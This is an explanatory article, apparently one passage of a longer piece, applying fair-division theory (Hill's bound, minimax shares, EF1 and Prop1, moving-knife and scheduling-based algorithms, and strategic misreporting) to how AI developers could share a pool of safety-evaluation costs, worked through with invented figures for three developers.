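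The cap falls partly because costs are measured as percentages of the developer's total. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, with four tasks at $225,000 each and a fifth estimated at $300,000 to $600,000, is one of three. At the low estimate her total is $1.2 million, her worst-task share is 25% and her cap is 50%, or $600,000. At the high estimate her total is $1.5 million, her worst-task share is 40% and her cap is 40%, which is also $600,000. The cap drops by ten percentage points, but she has to budget for the same amount.

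This happens because the small-task term, converted into money, depends only on what the other tasks cost. Here it is two thirds of $900,000, or $600,000. If the fifth task cost more than that, the cap would rise with it dollar for dollar. If the other costs stay the same, the cap in money never falls when the worst task becomes more expensive, so the formula is less odd than the percentages suggest. It also means that a developer can sometimes set a precise budget with only a rough quote for the worst task.

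It can do so in other ranges, though. If the fifth task cost only $225,000, like the rest, the worst-task share would be 20% and the cap would be 40% of $1,125,000, or $450,000. Raising that one quote by $75,000, to $300,000, would raise the cap by $150,000.

### When only an upper limit on the worst task is known

A developer may know that none of her tasks will exceed 40% of her total without knowing whether any will reach 40%. Hill's bound of 40% is then unsafe, because she might turn out to have four equal tasks, each 25% of her total, which would force a bundle of 50%.

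The monotone bound deals with this. It is the highest value that Hill's bound takes at any worst-task share up to α, so it never falls as α rises. With the same k as before, and for three or more developers:

monotone bound = the larger of (k + 1)α and (k + 2) / ((k + 1)n + 1)

If a developer divides (k + 1)n + 1 equal tasks into n bundles as evenly as possible, one bundle gets an extra task, and its share of the total is the fraction (k + 2) / ((k + 1)n + 1). For A and B, k is 0, so the calculation uses four equal tasks and the largest bundle has two of them, or 50%. For C, k is 1, so the largest bundle has three of seven equal tasks, or 42.9%.

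| Developer | α (%) | Hill's bound (%) | Monotone bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 26 | 49.3 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 42.9 |

B loses almost nothing by using the monotone bound because her worst-task share is just past a peak, but A loses 10 percentage points. If all seven tasks would cost A $20 million, she would have to set aside another $2 million to cover a risk that she can rule out by confirming that T1 makes up 40% of her costs.

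Li, Moulin and colleagues proved that no lower cap is possible for someone who knows only an upper limit on her worst-task share, which is the chore version of Hill's original result. They left open whether three or more people could all have the lower caps based on their actual worst tasks. Li, Li and Liu showed in September 2026 that they could. Until then, the monotone bound was the safe choice for every group of three or more, but now it is mostly useful when estimates are uncertain.

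A developer with a range of estimates can often get a lower bound than the monotone one by taking the highest value of Hill's bound within that range. If A is confident that her worst-task share is between 35% and 45%, her highest possible bound is 45%, compared with a monotone bound of 50%. She should check the whole range, because the highest value may lie between its ends. If B's worst-task share could be anywhere from 22% to 30%, the ends give 44% and 46.7%, but the bound peaks at 50% when the share is 25%, so B should plan for 50%.

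### Six developers and tasks that dominate

Six companies signed the White House accord, so a shared pool of evaluation work might have six members. Each member's proportional share would then be 16.7%. The table gives the caps for several worst-task shares, again with a list that reaches each cap.

| α (%) | Hill's bound (%) | Monotone bound (%) | A list that reaches Hill's bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
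| 10 | 22.5 | 23.1 | 10 and twelve of 7.5 |
| 15 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 15 and six of 14.2 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 20 and six of 13.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 28.6 | 25 and six of 12.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 and six of 10 |

The dip is still there, but it comes earlier and is much shallower. The bound peaks at 28.6%, when the worst task is one seventh of the total, and falls to 25% before rising again.

Adding members to a group never raises anyone's cap if the pool of tasks stays the same, but it helps some developers far more than others. B's cap would be 49.3% in a group of three, 37% in a group of four, 29.6% in a group of five, and 26%, the cost of T2, in any group of six or more. A's cap is already 40% with three developers, and new members wouldn't lower it. A company with one very large task might reasonably care more about getting a lower price for that task than about recruiting more members.

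With n developers, Hill's bound equals the cost of a developer's worst task once her worst-task share reaches 2/(n + 2). A and B have both reached this threshold. It is 40% for three developers, 25% for six and about 17% for ten, so in larger groups a task does not have to be especially big to determine someone's cap.

In that range, a developer who takes her worst task can take nothing else that costs her anything. If she does not take it, her other tasks may together cost her up to the same amount. A could therefore do T1 alone, or T2, T3 and T4, which cost her 36%. She could not add T5 to those three, since that would bring her to 44%. If a single task made up half or more of her total, the rest could never cost more than that task, and the cap would rule out only bundles that combine it with something else.

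When one task makes up 90% of a developer's costs, her cap is 90%. Her minimax share is also 90%, and no guarantee can be lower than that. She may still avoid the task, as A avoids T1 in the assignment where she bears 32%. A developer who could not bear the task should try to have it taken off the list, or agree on compensation, before she joins.

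## Assigning the tasks so that every cap is met

A, B and C have each calculated a cap from their own costs: 40% for A, 49.3% for B and 40% for C. Because the caps were calculated separately, it might be impossible to meet all three at once, as sometimes happens with the minimax share.

Hill's bound does not have this problem. Li, Moulin and colleagues proved that, for any additive costs, some assignment keeps every developer within her monotone bound, and they gave a fast method for finding one. They proved the same for the exact bound when there are two developers. Li, Li and Liu then settled the remaining cases by proving that, for any number of developers, some assignment keeps them all within their exact bounds, however different their worst-task shares. Their algorithm finds such an assignment in a number of steps that grows like m³ for m tasks, so doubling the number of tasks means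 about eight times as much work. They developed and verified the proof with help from OpenAI's Codex and checked all the arguments themselves.

Both methods derive from a cake-cutting procedure that Dubins and Spanier published in 1961. A knife moves slowly along the cake, and people call out when the piece is big enough for them. With tasks, the bundle grows until a developer would refuse any more, and the developer who can tolerate the most takes it.

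### Ranks instead of tasks

The knife has to move along an ordered list, but the seven tasks have no natural order, since A's worst task is T1 and B's is T2. The algorithm therefore first sorts each developer's costs from highest to lowest, then works with the positions in the sorted lists, called ranks.

| Rank | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (T1) | 26 (T2) | 20 (T1) |
| 2 | 12 (T2) | 20 (T1) | 20 (T3) |
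| 3 | 12 (T3) | 18 (T3) | 16 (T2) |
| 4 | 12 (T4) | 12 (T4) | 14 (T4) |
| 5 | 8 (T5) | 10 (T5) | 12 (T5) |
| 6 | 8 (T6) | 8 (T6) | 10 (T6) |
| 7 | 8 (T7) | 6 (T7) | 8 (T7) |

The algorithm temporarily treats rank 1 as an imaginary task that costs A 40, B 26 and C 20. The developers now all rank the tasks in the same order, so whoever takes the top-ranked tasks spares the others the ones that cost them most. The caps stay the same because sorting a developer's costs changes neither their total nor the largest of them.

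### Who takes the first ranks

Each developer starts at rank 1 and adds ranks in order as long as her total stays within her cap. A can take rank 1, for a total of exactly 40, but rank 2 would bring her to 52. B can take ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 46, but rank 3 would bring her to 64, over her cap of 49.3. C can also take ranks 1 and 2, for a total of exactly 40.

The developer who gets furthest takes her run of ranks and leaves. B and C are tied here, and the proof works whichever goes first. Suppose C goes first and takes ranks 1 and 2. A and B then have to divide ranks 3 to 7.

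With more than three developers, the others would compute new caps for the remaining ranks, with one developer fewer, and repeat the procedure until only two were left. But if at most one of the remaining ranks costs some developer anything, she takes them all, since a single task never exceeds her cap.

The guarantee depends on the developer who gets furthest going first. Suppose A had taken only rank 1. B and C would then have divided ranks 2 to 7, which are worth 80 to C. Her worst remaining task would have been 20, a quarter of the 80, and Hill's bound for two developers at that share is 56.25%. 56.25% of 80 is 45% of her original total, 5 points above her cap. C could split those six ranks into two bundles of 40, but a cap based only on the worst task is the same whether or not such a split exists.

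### Why nobody's cap rises

When C takes ranks 1 and 2 instead, A has 48 left, with a worst task of 12, and her cap falls from 40 to 27 for a division between two. B has 54 left, with a worst task of 18, and her cap falls from 49.3 to 36. Any division that meets the new caps therefore also meets the original ones.

Li, Li and Liu call this property tail domination. For three developers it has a short proof when k, the number of full rounds in the formula for Hill's bound, is 0, as it is for A and B. Let d be a developer's old cap, T her total cost for the remaining tasks and p her cost for the worst of them. The run already assigned included her rank-1 task, which cost her α, so T is at most 1 − α. By the small-task term of the formula, 1 − α is at most 3d/2. If p is more than d/2, she can put that task in one bundle and everything else, which costs less than d, in the other. If p is at most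 d/2, she can add the tasks one by one to whichever bundle is lighter. The two bundles then differ by at most p, so the heavier one costs at most (T + p)/2, which is at most d. The same argument works for any list with the same T and p, so Hill's bound for the remaining tasks cannot exceed d either.

The argument for four or more developers has to use the fact that the one who left had got furthest. Let n be the number of developers before she left. Consider any remaining developer, and scale her costs so that her total was 1. On that scale, let C be what the departed developer's run would cost her, and let p be what the next rank would cost her. She had got no further than the developer who left, so the run and the next rank together would have put her over her cap: C + p > d. Her new cap comes from the formula with n − 1 developers. Replacing the correct k in that formula with another whole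 number never lowers the value, so it is enough to find one whole number that gives a value of at most d.

1. If p is at most d/(k + 2), use k + 1. The large-task term is (k + 2)p, which is at most d. The small-task term depends on what would remain after the next rank too, and that is less than 1 − d. The term is therefore less than (k + 3)(1 − d) / ((n − 1)(k + 2)). This is at most d, because a cap with this k is never below (k + 3) / (n(k + 2) + 1).
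2. If p is more than d/(k + 2), keep k. The large-task term is (k + 1)p, which is at most (k + 1)α and so at most d. The run must have contained at least k + 1 tasks, since no k + 1 tasks can exceed d. One was her worst task and the others each cost her at least p. Without the run and the next rank, she therefore has at most 1 − α − (k + 1)p left. The old small-task term shows that 1 − α is at most n(k + 1)d/(k + 2), so what she has left is less than (n − 1)(k + 1)d/(k + 2). That makes the new small-task term less than d.

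A developer with large tasks remaining has therefore already avoided several tasks at least as large, and one with only small tasks remaining can spread them evenly enough. The step from three developers to two needs separate treatment because the formula for two developers has extra ranges, but the same two cases work when k is at least 2.

Li, Moulin and colleagues did not need this argument because they used the monotone bound. A remaining developer's worst task cannot be worse for her than her worst task was before, which puts an upper limit on its share of her remaining total. They computed her new cap from that limit and showed that each run removes enough from her total to keep the new cap from exceeding the old one. Using the limit in place of the actual share is safe only if the cap never falls as the share rises. The exact bound does fall in places, such as between shares of 25%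 and 40% with three developers, so her real cap could be higher than the one computed from the limit. The older proof did not rule that out.

### The last two developers

When two developers remain, one divides the ranks into two bundles and the other chooses. The chooser's bundle carries at most half of her cost for what remains, and Hill's bound for two developers is never below half. The divider is sure to meet her current cap if both bundles are within it.

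Suppose A divides the remaining tasks. They total 48 for her and her cap is 27, so each of the two bundles must total between 21 and 27. She puts ranks 3 and 4 in one bundle and ranks 5, 6 and 7 in the other, and each totals 24 for her. For B, the first bundle totals 30 and the second totals 24, so B chooses the second and A takes the first.

A could find this split by trial and error, but that is hard for long lists. The earlier proof for two developers had the divider find her most even split, which is NP-hard. Li, Li and Liu noticed that she doesn't need the most even split, because a less even one can still meet Hill's bound. If her largest remaining task makes up at least a third of the remaining cost, she can put it in a bundle by itself. Otherwise, the range of acceptable bundle costs is at least three sevenths as wide as that task's cost, and a rough search will find a bundle within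 it.

The search adds the tasks one at a time, sorts the resulting bundles into narrow bands by cost, and keeps only one bundle from each band. The authors run it twice, keeping the highest-cost bundle in each band the first time and the lowest-cost bundle the second, and prove that at least one of the two runs ends with an acceptable bundle. With 40 tasks, there are about a trillion bundles but never more than about 7,500 bands. This search accounts for the m³ in the running time.

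### From ranks back to tasks

C now owns ranks 1 and 2, A owns 3 and 4, and B owns 5, 6 and 7. To assign the tasks, the algorithm goes through the ranks from 7 to 1, and at each rank the owner takes whichever remaining task costs it least.

B goes first and takes T7, T6 and T5. A then picks from T1 to T4. T2, T3 and T4 each cost A 12, and ties are broken by task number, so A takes T2 for rank 4 and T3 for rank 3. C takes the remaining two tasks, T4 for rank 2 and T1 for rank 1.

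| Developer | Ranks | Cost of the ranks | Tasks | Cost of the tasks | Hill's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 24 | T2, T3 | 24 | 40 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 24 | T5, T6, T7 | 24 | 49.3 |
| C | 1, 2 | 40 | T1, T4 | 34 | 40 |

C does better than her ranks suggested, because her rank 2 stood for a task that costs her 20 and she got T4, which costs her 14. Huang and Lu, who adapted this conversion to chores from earlier work by Bouveret and Lemaître, prove that it never gives a rank's owner a task that costs her more than the one the rank stood for. When rank 4 comes up, for example, exactly four tasks remain. Even if they are its owner's four worst, the least costly of them is her fourth-worst task, whose cost is what the rank stood for. If the others have already taken some of her worst tasks, her cost may be lower.

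The organisers should decide in advance how to break ties and who divides at the end. If B had won the tie with C in the first round, B could have ended up with T1 and T4, for 32 points, and C with T5, T6 and T7, for 30. Everyone would still be within their cap, but B would have 8 more points and C 4 fewer.

### How a developer checks the result

C can check the outcome without following the steps above. She adds up her own costs for T1 and T4, gets 34, and compares this with her cap of 40. She does not need to know anyone else's costs or trust the organisers' software. The check is equally simple with 40 tasks.

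A developer can use this check to confirm that the organisers kept their promise to her, but not that they applied the procedure correctly or that the other developers gave honest figures. C could in fact have lowered her own burden by misreporting her figures. The same check works for an assignment that the developers reach by bargaining. If A, B and C agree on another division and all three sums are below the caps, that division is as valid as the algorithm's.

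### Better assignments within the caps

The developers may well want to bargain, because the algorithm stops as soon as it has an assignment within the caps. *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores* (2021) defines an assignment as Pareto optimal if no other assignment makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. It gives a fast method for finding Pareto optimal assignments that also pass EF1, the envy test, but only when the burden of each task on a developer takes one of two values.

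The assignment in the table happens to be Pareto optimal. It might not have been if B, rather than A, had divided the last five ranks. B could have put ranks 3 and 5 in one bundle and ranks 4, 6 and 7 in the other, at costs to B of 28 and 26. A would have chosen ranks 3 and 5, which cost her 20. After the conversion, A would do T2 and T5 for 20, B would do T4, T6 and T7 for 26, and C would do T1 and T3 for 40. All three would be within their caps, but the assignment would not be Pareto optimal, because swapping C's T3 for A's T2 would reduce C's cost to 36 without changing A's.

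A swap like this can't break a cap, because nobody's cost goes up. The organisers can therefore start from the algorithm's assignment and keep making such improvements until none is left. There are finitely many assignments, so they must eventually reach one that is Pareto optimal and still within every cap. The same argument doesn't work for EF1, since an improvement for one developer can make another envious. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025) proved that chores always have an assignment that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal, resolving a major open problem.

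Such an assignment is known to exist for Hill's bound, but Li, Moulin and colleagues and Li, Li and Liu both leave open whether there is a fast way to find it. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) shows that testing whether an assignment of goods is Pareto optimal is computationally hard even for two people. The result carries over to two developers dividing tasks, because avoiding one bundle of tasks means taking the other.

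The three burdens in the table add up to 82, but the lowest possible total is 78. The developers can reach it within all the caps if A does T2, T3 and T5 for a burden of 32, B does T4, T6 and T7 for 26, and C does only T1 for 20. This is also better than the earlier assignment with burdens of 32, 28 and 28, because B and C bear less and A bears the same. But A and B each bear only 24 under the algorithm's assignment, so they would have little reason to switch unless C offered something in return.

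The caps can also rule out the assignment with the lowest total cost. *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (Sun, Chen and Doan, 2021) compares the lowest total cost that meets a fairness standard with the lowest possible total, using scaled costs. In the worst case, keeping each of n developers within twice their minimax share multiplies the total by at least (n + 3)/6. Hill's bound is always less than twice the minimax share, so its worst-case factor must be at least as high. For six developers, that factor is at least 1.5. For three developers the formula gives 1, so it doesn't show whether the total must rise.

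In *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?*, Li, Sun and Xing (2024) prefer to measure the difference between the two totals. They find that requiring EF1 never adds more than 100 points, the total for one developer doing every task, however many developers there are. In the example, the three caps sum to 129.3, so any assignment within them is at most about 51 points above the minimum of 78.

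These sums count a percentage point equally for every developer, though a point may represent very different amounts of money. Suppose that the seven tasks together would cost A $20 million, B $5 million and C $20 million. B is then the cheapest at every task and could do the whole list for $5 million, but that would be 100% of her total, about twice her cap. The cheapest assignment within the caps gives T1, T4, T6 and T7 to B and the other three tasks to A, for a total of $8.7 million. C does nothing, which is allowed because a cap sets no minimum. The algorithm's assignment costs $12.8 million because the algorithm uses only percentages and does not account for B's lower costs in dollars.

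Organisers who want to minimise cost should therefore search for the cheapest assignment within the caps. With three developers and seven tasks, there are only 2,187 assignments, so a computer can check them all. Longer task lists need the kind of optimisation software that companies already use to assign jobs to workers with limited hours, with each developer's cap replacing the limit on hours. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment meets every cap, and the algorithm finds one that organisers can use if the search takes too long.

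## Choosing between this cap and other standards of fairness

Hill's bound caps B's share at 49.3% of her total cost, but her minimax share is 34%, meaning she could split the seven tasks so that no bundle costs her more than that. If all seven would cost her $5 million, she has to reserve about $770,000 more under Hill's bound than under a cap set at her minimax share. C's bound is 6 percentage points above C's minimax share, while both of A's figures are 40%. Organisers who find B's cap too loose could base the caps on the minimax share instead, or drop caps and test the finished assignment for fairness.

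### When someone must exceed her minimax share

The minimax share would be the best possible cap, but groups of three or more cannot always keep everyone within it. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, give the worst case found so far, in which eleven chores are divided among two pairs of participants, with identical costs within each pair.

| Chore | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
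|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each of the first pair | 19 | 40 | 31 | 37 | 16 | 37 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 31 | 59 |
| Cost to each of the second pair | 21 | 45 | 27 | 39 | 15 | 39 | 24 | 45 | 24 | 27 | 54 |

Each row adds up to 360, and each participant can split the chores into four bundles of exactly 90. The first pair's even split is abc, def, ghi and jk. For the second pair, those bundles total 93, 93, 93 and 81, so both of them need jk to stay within 90, and only one can have it. The second pair's even split is dgj, aek, bh and cfi. For the first pair, those bundles total 93, 94, 80 and 93, so both of them need bh. Ezra and Garbuz checked all 4,194,304 assignments by computer, and in every one somebody bears at least 93, which is 31/30 of her minimax share.

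The shortfall is small, since the minimax share here is 25% of each participant's total and 93 is 25.8%. Hill's bound would be 32.8% for the first pair and 31.9% for the second. Organisers who chose Hill's bound only because of cases like this one would accept caps about seven percentage points higher to avoid a miss of less than one point. The worst known case for three participants is even milder, requiring a cap of only 44/43 times the minimax share. Worse cases may exist, so anyone who wants to put a multiple of the minimax share in a contract needs a factor that has been proved sufficient in every case.

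### A factor borrowed from job scheduling

Huang and Segal-Halevi (2024), in *A Reduction from Chores Allocation to Job Scheduling*, proved that 13/11, or about 118%, is always enough. Their factor is lower for small groups: 20/17 for four to seven participants and 15/13 for three. (Ezra and Garbuz mention that a stronger guarantee is known for three.)

The proof relies on an old factory problem. A manager has several identical machines and a list of jobs, and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. If the machines stand for bundles of tasks and the running times stand for one developer's costs, the earliest possible finishing time is that developer's minimax share.

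A simple method called First Fit Decreasing gives good schedules. The manager sets a time limit for the machines and fills them one at a time. For each machine, she goes through the remaining jobs from longest to shortest, adding every job that still fits. MultiFit, a method from 1978, repeats this with different limits to find a low one at which every job fits. Later researchers showed that if any schedule can finish by a certain time, First Fit Decreasing places every job when the limit is 13/11 of that time.

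Huang and Lu adapted the method to people with different costs. They replace the tasks with ranks, as in the moving-knife procedure, so that everyone agrees on the order. Each developer's limit is some multiple of her own minimax share. The organisers go through the ranks from the most costly down, adding each one to a bundle if at least one remaining developer could still accept the bundle. When no more ranks can be added, a developer who can accept the bundle takes it and leaves.

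Nobody can exceed her limit this way, but a task might be left over at the end. Huang and Lu proved that this never happens if the limits are 11/9 of the minimax shares. Huang and Segal-Halevi lowered the factor by showing that any failure here would also be a failure of the scheduling method:

1. They measure every bundle by the costs of the developer who is served last. She was present while the organisers built all the earlier bundles, so they never skipped a rank that she could have accepted. By her costs, each bundle therefore uses up the large tasks at least as fast as First Fit Decreasing would with her limit.
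2. Some earlier bundles may be over her limit, because someone else was willing to take them. First Fit Decreasing could never produce such a bundle. They remove the tasks and bundles that don't matter to the failure, then reduce the cost of each task that pushes a bundle over her limit until all the bundles fit.
3. The leftover task is still left over after these changes. The result is a list of jobs that First Fit Decreasing cannot place within the same limit. At 13/11 of the minimax share no such list exists, so there was no leftover task to begin with.

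In the example, the factor of 15/13 gives limits of 46.2% for A and 39.2% for B and C. All three could accept rank 1, but none could add rank 2. C could add rank 3 for a total of 36, so she takes ranks 1 and 3. A takes ranks 2, 4, 5 and 6 for 40, which leaves only rank 7 for B. In terms of the original tasks, A does T2, T3, T5 and T6 for 40%, C does T1 and T4 for 34%, and B writes the briefings for 6%. Everyone is within her limit, but B does very little because the method fills each bundle as far as it can before starting the next. Organisers would probably want to use the method to show that the caps are achievable, then look for a more even division.

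*(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible factor approaches 1 as the number of participants, n, grows. But the bound's excess over 1 shrinks only like the 24th root of (log log n)/(log n), times an unspecified constant. For a million participants, that root is still above 0.9. The result is a real advance in the theory, but it doesn't help when there are only six companies.

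### Caps based on a split the developer submits

Organisers could therefore offer every developer in a group of three a cap of 15/13 of her minimax share. Compared with Hill's bound, B's cap would fall by about 10 points and C's by less than 1, while A's would rise by about 6. Organisers can't offer each developer the lower of her two caps, because each theorem guarantees only that some assignment meets its own set of caps, and there may be no assignment that meets a mixture of the two.

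Li, Moulin and colleagues object that even checking a multiple of the minimax share means solving an NP-hard problem. This is true if the cap has to be exact, but organisers can avoid most of the difficulty. Each developer could submit her own split, with her cap set at 15/13 of its heaviest bundle. That bundle can't be lighter than her minimax share, so the caps are still achievable, and anyone who has her cost list can check the figure by addition. A poor split raises only her own cap. The quick sorting rule gave B bundles of 36%, 34% and 30%, so her cap from that split would be 41.5%, still well below 49.3%.

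A bigger drawback is that the cap depends on a developer's whole list of costs, not just her worst task and her total. If the quote for T5 changes, B has to look for a new split, and the other developers have to review her figures again.

Organisers who don't want to collect cost lists could let the developers take turns choosing tasks, so that each developer only has to say which task it wants. *On picking sequences for chores* (Feige and Huang, 2022) gives an order of turns that keeps each participant within 8/5 of her minimax share if she always picks the least costly task remaining. The resulting cap is much looser, at 64% for A and 54.4% for B and C.

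### Testing the finished assignment

Under proportionality up to one task (Prop1), each developer may leave out one task from its bundle and passes if the remaining tasks cost it no more than its proportional share. EF1, the envy test, instead compares the remaining tasks with every other developer's bundle.

The algorithm for Hill's bound gave T2 and T3 to A; T5, T6 and T7 to B; and T1 and T4 to C. A and B each bear 24%, which is below 33.3%, so they pass Prop1 without leaving out a task. C bears 34%, or 14% without T1, so it passes too. A envies nobody, because it would bear 24% with B's bundle and 52% with C's. B envies nobody either, because it would bear 44% and 32% with the other bundles. C envies B, because it would bear 30% with B's bundle, but it would not envy B if T1 were left out, so the assignment passes both tests.

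EF1 has a real advantage over any cap, because it takes into account what the other developers are assigned. In one assignment from the discussion of costs in dollars, B does four tasks, which make up 46% of her total, A does the other three, and C does none. All three developers are within their Hill's bounds, but B has good reason to complain about C. The assignment fails EF1, because even without T1 B bears 26%, while C bears nothing. An assignment that passes EF1 is also easy to produce. Sun and colleagues note that the participants can take turns choosing. If A goes first, B second and C third, and they break ties by task number, they bear 32%, 18% and 30%.

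Neither test gives B a budget figure, however. Whether her bundle passes EF1 depends on the other bundles, which nobody knows until the tasks have been assigned. She can work out only a loose limit from her worst-task share α. Prop1 allows her at most her proportional share plus one task, or 1/n + α. EF1 allows her slightly less, at most 1/n + (1 − 1/n)α, because her bundle without its worst task costs no more than any other bundle, and the bundles total 100%.

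| Basis of the cap | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Can organisers always meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax share | 40 | 34 | 34 | No |
| 15/13 of the minimax share | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | Yes |
| Hill's bound | 40 | 49.3 | 40 | Yes |
| Limit implied by EF1 | 60 | 50.7 | 46.7 | Yes |
| Limit implied by Prop1 | 73.3 | 59.3 | 53.3 | Yes |

Hill's bound is never above the limit implied by EF1. If all the developers had the same costs, some assignment would satisfy EF1. None of its bundles would exceed the EF1 limit, so the minimax share could not exceed it either. This holds for every list of costs with the same worst-task share, including the one with the highest minimax share, which sets Hill's bound. The two figures are equal when the worst task is exactly 1/(n + 1) of the total. B's worst task is close to that share, so EF1 would give her nearly as good a guarantee.

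Two assignments that pass EF1 can also place very different burdens on the same developer. Sun and colleagues give an example with three participants and seven chores, in which doing all seven would be a burden of 15 for one participant. Her minimax share is 5, but she bears 3 in an assignment where nobody envies anybody and 7 in another that passes EF1.

Prop1 has an odder weakness, because a change can turn a pass into a fail even if it leaves nobody worse off. Among three developers, one who bears 40% in a single task passes, because without that task she bears nothing. If she swapped it for thirteen tasks of 3% each, she would bear only 39% but would fail, because she would still bear 36% without one of them. Li, Moulin and colleagues count this as a serious practical limitation. A cap doesn't have this problem.

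### How far Hill's bound is from the minimax share

Li, Moulin and colleagues proved that with n developers, Hill's bound is at most 2n/(n + 1) times the minimax share. This limit is 1.5 times the share for three developers and about 1.71 times for six.

The gap between Hill's bound and the minimax share can be largest when the worst task is 1/(n + 1) of a developer's total. With three developers, that is 25%, and Hill's bound peaks there at 50%. But a developer could have three tasks of 25% and three of 8.3%, which pair into three equal bundles, giving a minimax share of 33.3%. Developer B is close to this case, with a worst-task share of 26% and a list that happens to divide well.

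| Developer | Minimax share (%) | Hill's bound (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| B | 34 | 49.3 | 1.45 |
| C | 34 | 40 | 1.18 |

With three developers, the ratio can exceed 4/3 only if the worst-task share is between about 22% and 33%. With six developers, the range is about 7% to 20%. There is no gap once the worst task alone determines Hill's bound.

These are limits for the worst lists. Li, Moulin and colleagues ran two experiments to see what happens on ordinary ones. In the first, they cut a line of length 1 at random points and used the lengths of the pieces as the costs of the items. They made 100 lists for each combination of group size and number of items they tried, and for each list they divided Hill's bound by the minimax share. For groups of six and seven, the ratio was below 1.1 in over 80% of the lists and never above 1.6.

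Some of the good results for Hill's bound may come from the random cuts, though, which tend to leave one big piece. When the line is cut into ten pieces, the largest averages about 29% of the total, and with six participants the two figures are equal whenever the largest piece is at least 25%.

The second experiment used figures people had entered on Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly. The full data set has 8,409 divisions from October 2014 to May 2020, with 22,530 participants and 42,469 items. The researchers drew 10,000 cost functions from it at random and scaled each to a total of 1. Over 65% of these functions had a ratio below 1.1. The ratio was between 1.6 and 1.7 for 173 functions and between 1.7 and 1.8 for 26, and none was higher.

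The Spliddit results are not a reliable guide to a pool of audit tasks. None of the figures are audit costs, and the average division had fewer than three participants and about five items. The ratio can't exceed 1.33 in a group of two or 1.5 in a group of three, so small groups keep the overall results low. The 26 highest ratios must all have come from groups of at least six, because smaller groups can't produce a ratio above 1.7.

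The size of the largest task matters most for a real pool. Suppose six companies share one human trial that would cost any one of them $2 million and ten benchmarks at $200,000 each. The trial is half of the total, so Hill's bound equals the minimax share, and the companies give up nothing by using it. If they instead share about a dozen mid-sized tests, and the largest is 15% of the total, Hill's bound is 28.3%, while the minimax share could be as low as 16.7%. In that case the companies have good reason to look for a tighter bound.

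### Which standard to use

If the companies want to write a cap into an agreement, Hill's bound is the best choice. The formula fits in a single clause, organisers can always meet it, and a finance department can check it without seeing anyone else's costs. A company can also estimate its cap while the smaller tasks are still uncertain, as long as it has a good idea of its worst task and its total. The main exception is a group in which most members, like B, have a worst task near 1/(n + 1) of their total. They would do better with a multiple of the minimax share based on splits they submit, if they are willing to show one another their full cost lists.

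Organisers who can collect all the costs, run a search and negotiate each round should aim for the minimax share itself. They can usually reach it, because it rarely fails and ordinary optimisation software can handle a list of a few dozen tasks.

The agreement can combine the two standards by setting Hill's bound as the cap. In each round, the organisers can then look for the assignment within those caps that minimises the highest ratio of burden to minimax share. Hill's bound is never below the minimax share, so if some assignment keeps every developer within its minimax share, this search will find one that does. If none exists, the agreed caps still limit each developer's burden. This assumes that the developers report their costs honestly and are equally responsible for the work.

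EF1 is most useful for choosing between assignments that are already within the caps, especially if members are likely to compare workloads. For example, in the assignment with the lowest total percentage, A, B and C bear 32%, 26% and 20%, each at most four fifths of that member's minimax share. C does only T1, which might look unfair to A and B, but the assignment passes EF1 because, although A would envy B and B would envy C, neither would if she left out her own worst task.

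## What the cap still promises when costs are private

Each developer reports her own column of the cost table. The organisers don't know what a loss-of-control test would really cost C, and C has a reason to exaggerate if she wants to avoid it. A developer who reports honestly stays within her cap whatever the others report, but she can sometimes lower her own cost by misreporting.

### Why honesty is safe

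The assignment algorithm uses only the costs that developers report. It gives each developer a bundle that costs no more than her cap, with both the bundle's cost and the cap calculated from her own report. If she reports truthfully, her bundle costs no more than her true cap. This holds even if other developers misreport, because the guarantee must hold for every combination of cost functions. Babaioff and Feige therefore describe honesty as a "safe strategy".

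B can join knowing that she will never bear more than 49.3%, even if A and C coordinate their lies. All her costs are even numbers, so the most her cap actually allows is 48%, for example from T1, T3 and T5. For A and C, the most burdensome permitted bundle costs exactly 40%.

The same argument limits the share each developer bears when everyone reports strategically. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each developer makes a single report, and none could lower her cost by changing it while the others keep theirs. If B bore more than 48%, she could switch to her honest figures and bear at most 48%, whatever A and C had reported. B therefore never bears more than 48% in equilibrium, and by the same reasoning A and C never bear more than 40%. Babaioff and Feige extend the argument to lotteries, where it limits the expected cost of anyone who cares only about averages.

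Some algorithms have no pure equilibrium, so this result guarantees nothing for them. Babaioff and Feige show that the organisers can always choose a procedure that has one. The developers report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and a fixed rule then picks an assignment within the caps. The last developer can work out her best report, the one before her can predict that reply and choose her own report accordingly, and so on back to the first. But these calculations may be very hard, and the developers would have to show their figures to competitors.

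Comparable results for envy tests are harder to prove. *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (2021) shows that when people take turns choosing goods, every pure equilibrium is envy-free up to one good (EF1) when judged by their true values. That proof covers one procedure, while the argument for caps covers any procedure that respects them.

### How C can pass work to B

The following calculations use the same invented costs and are not published findings. With honest reports, the algorithm gave C tasks T1 and T4, at a cost of 34%. Suppose C instead reports her costs for T1 to T7 as 14, 12, 40, 10, 9, 8 and 7. She has doubled her reported cost for T3 and reduced the others to keep the total at 100.

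C's cap is still 40, but her reported cost for rank 1 is now 40, which leaves no room for a second rank. B therefore gets furthest down the ranking and leaves with ranks 1 and 2. A divides the rest as before, with ranks 3 and 4 in one bundle and ranks 5, 6 and 7 in the other. By C's false figures these bundles cost 22 and 24, so she chooses ranks 3 and 4. Converted back to tasks, A takes T5, T6 and T7, C takes T4 and T2, and B takes T3 and T1. C's true cost falls by 4 points to 30%, while B's rises from 24% to 38%.

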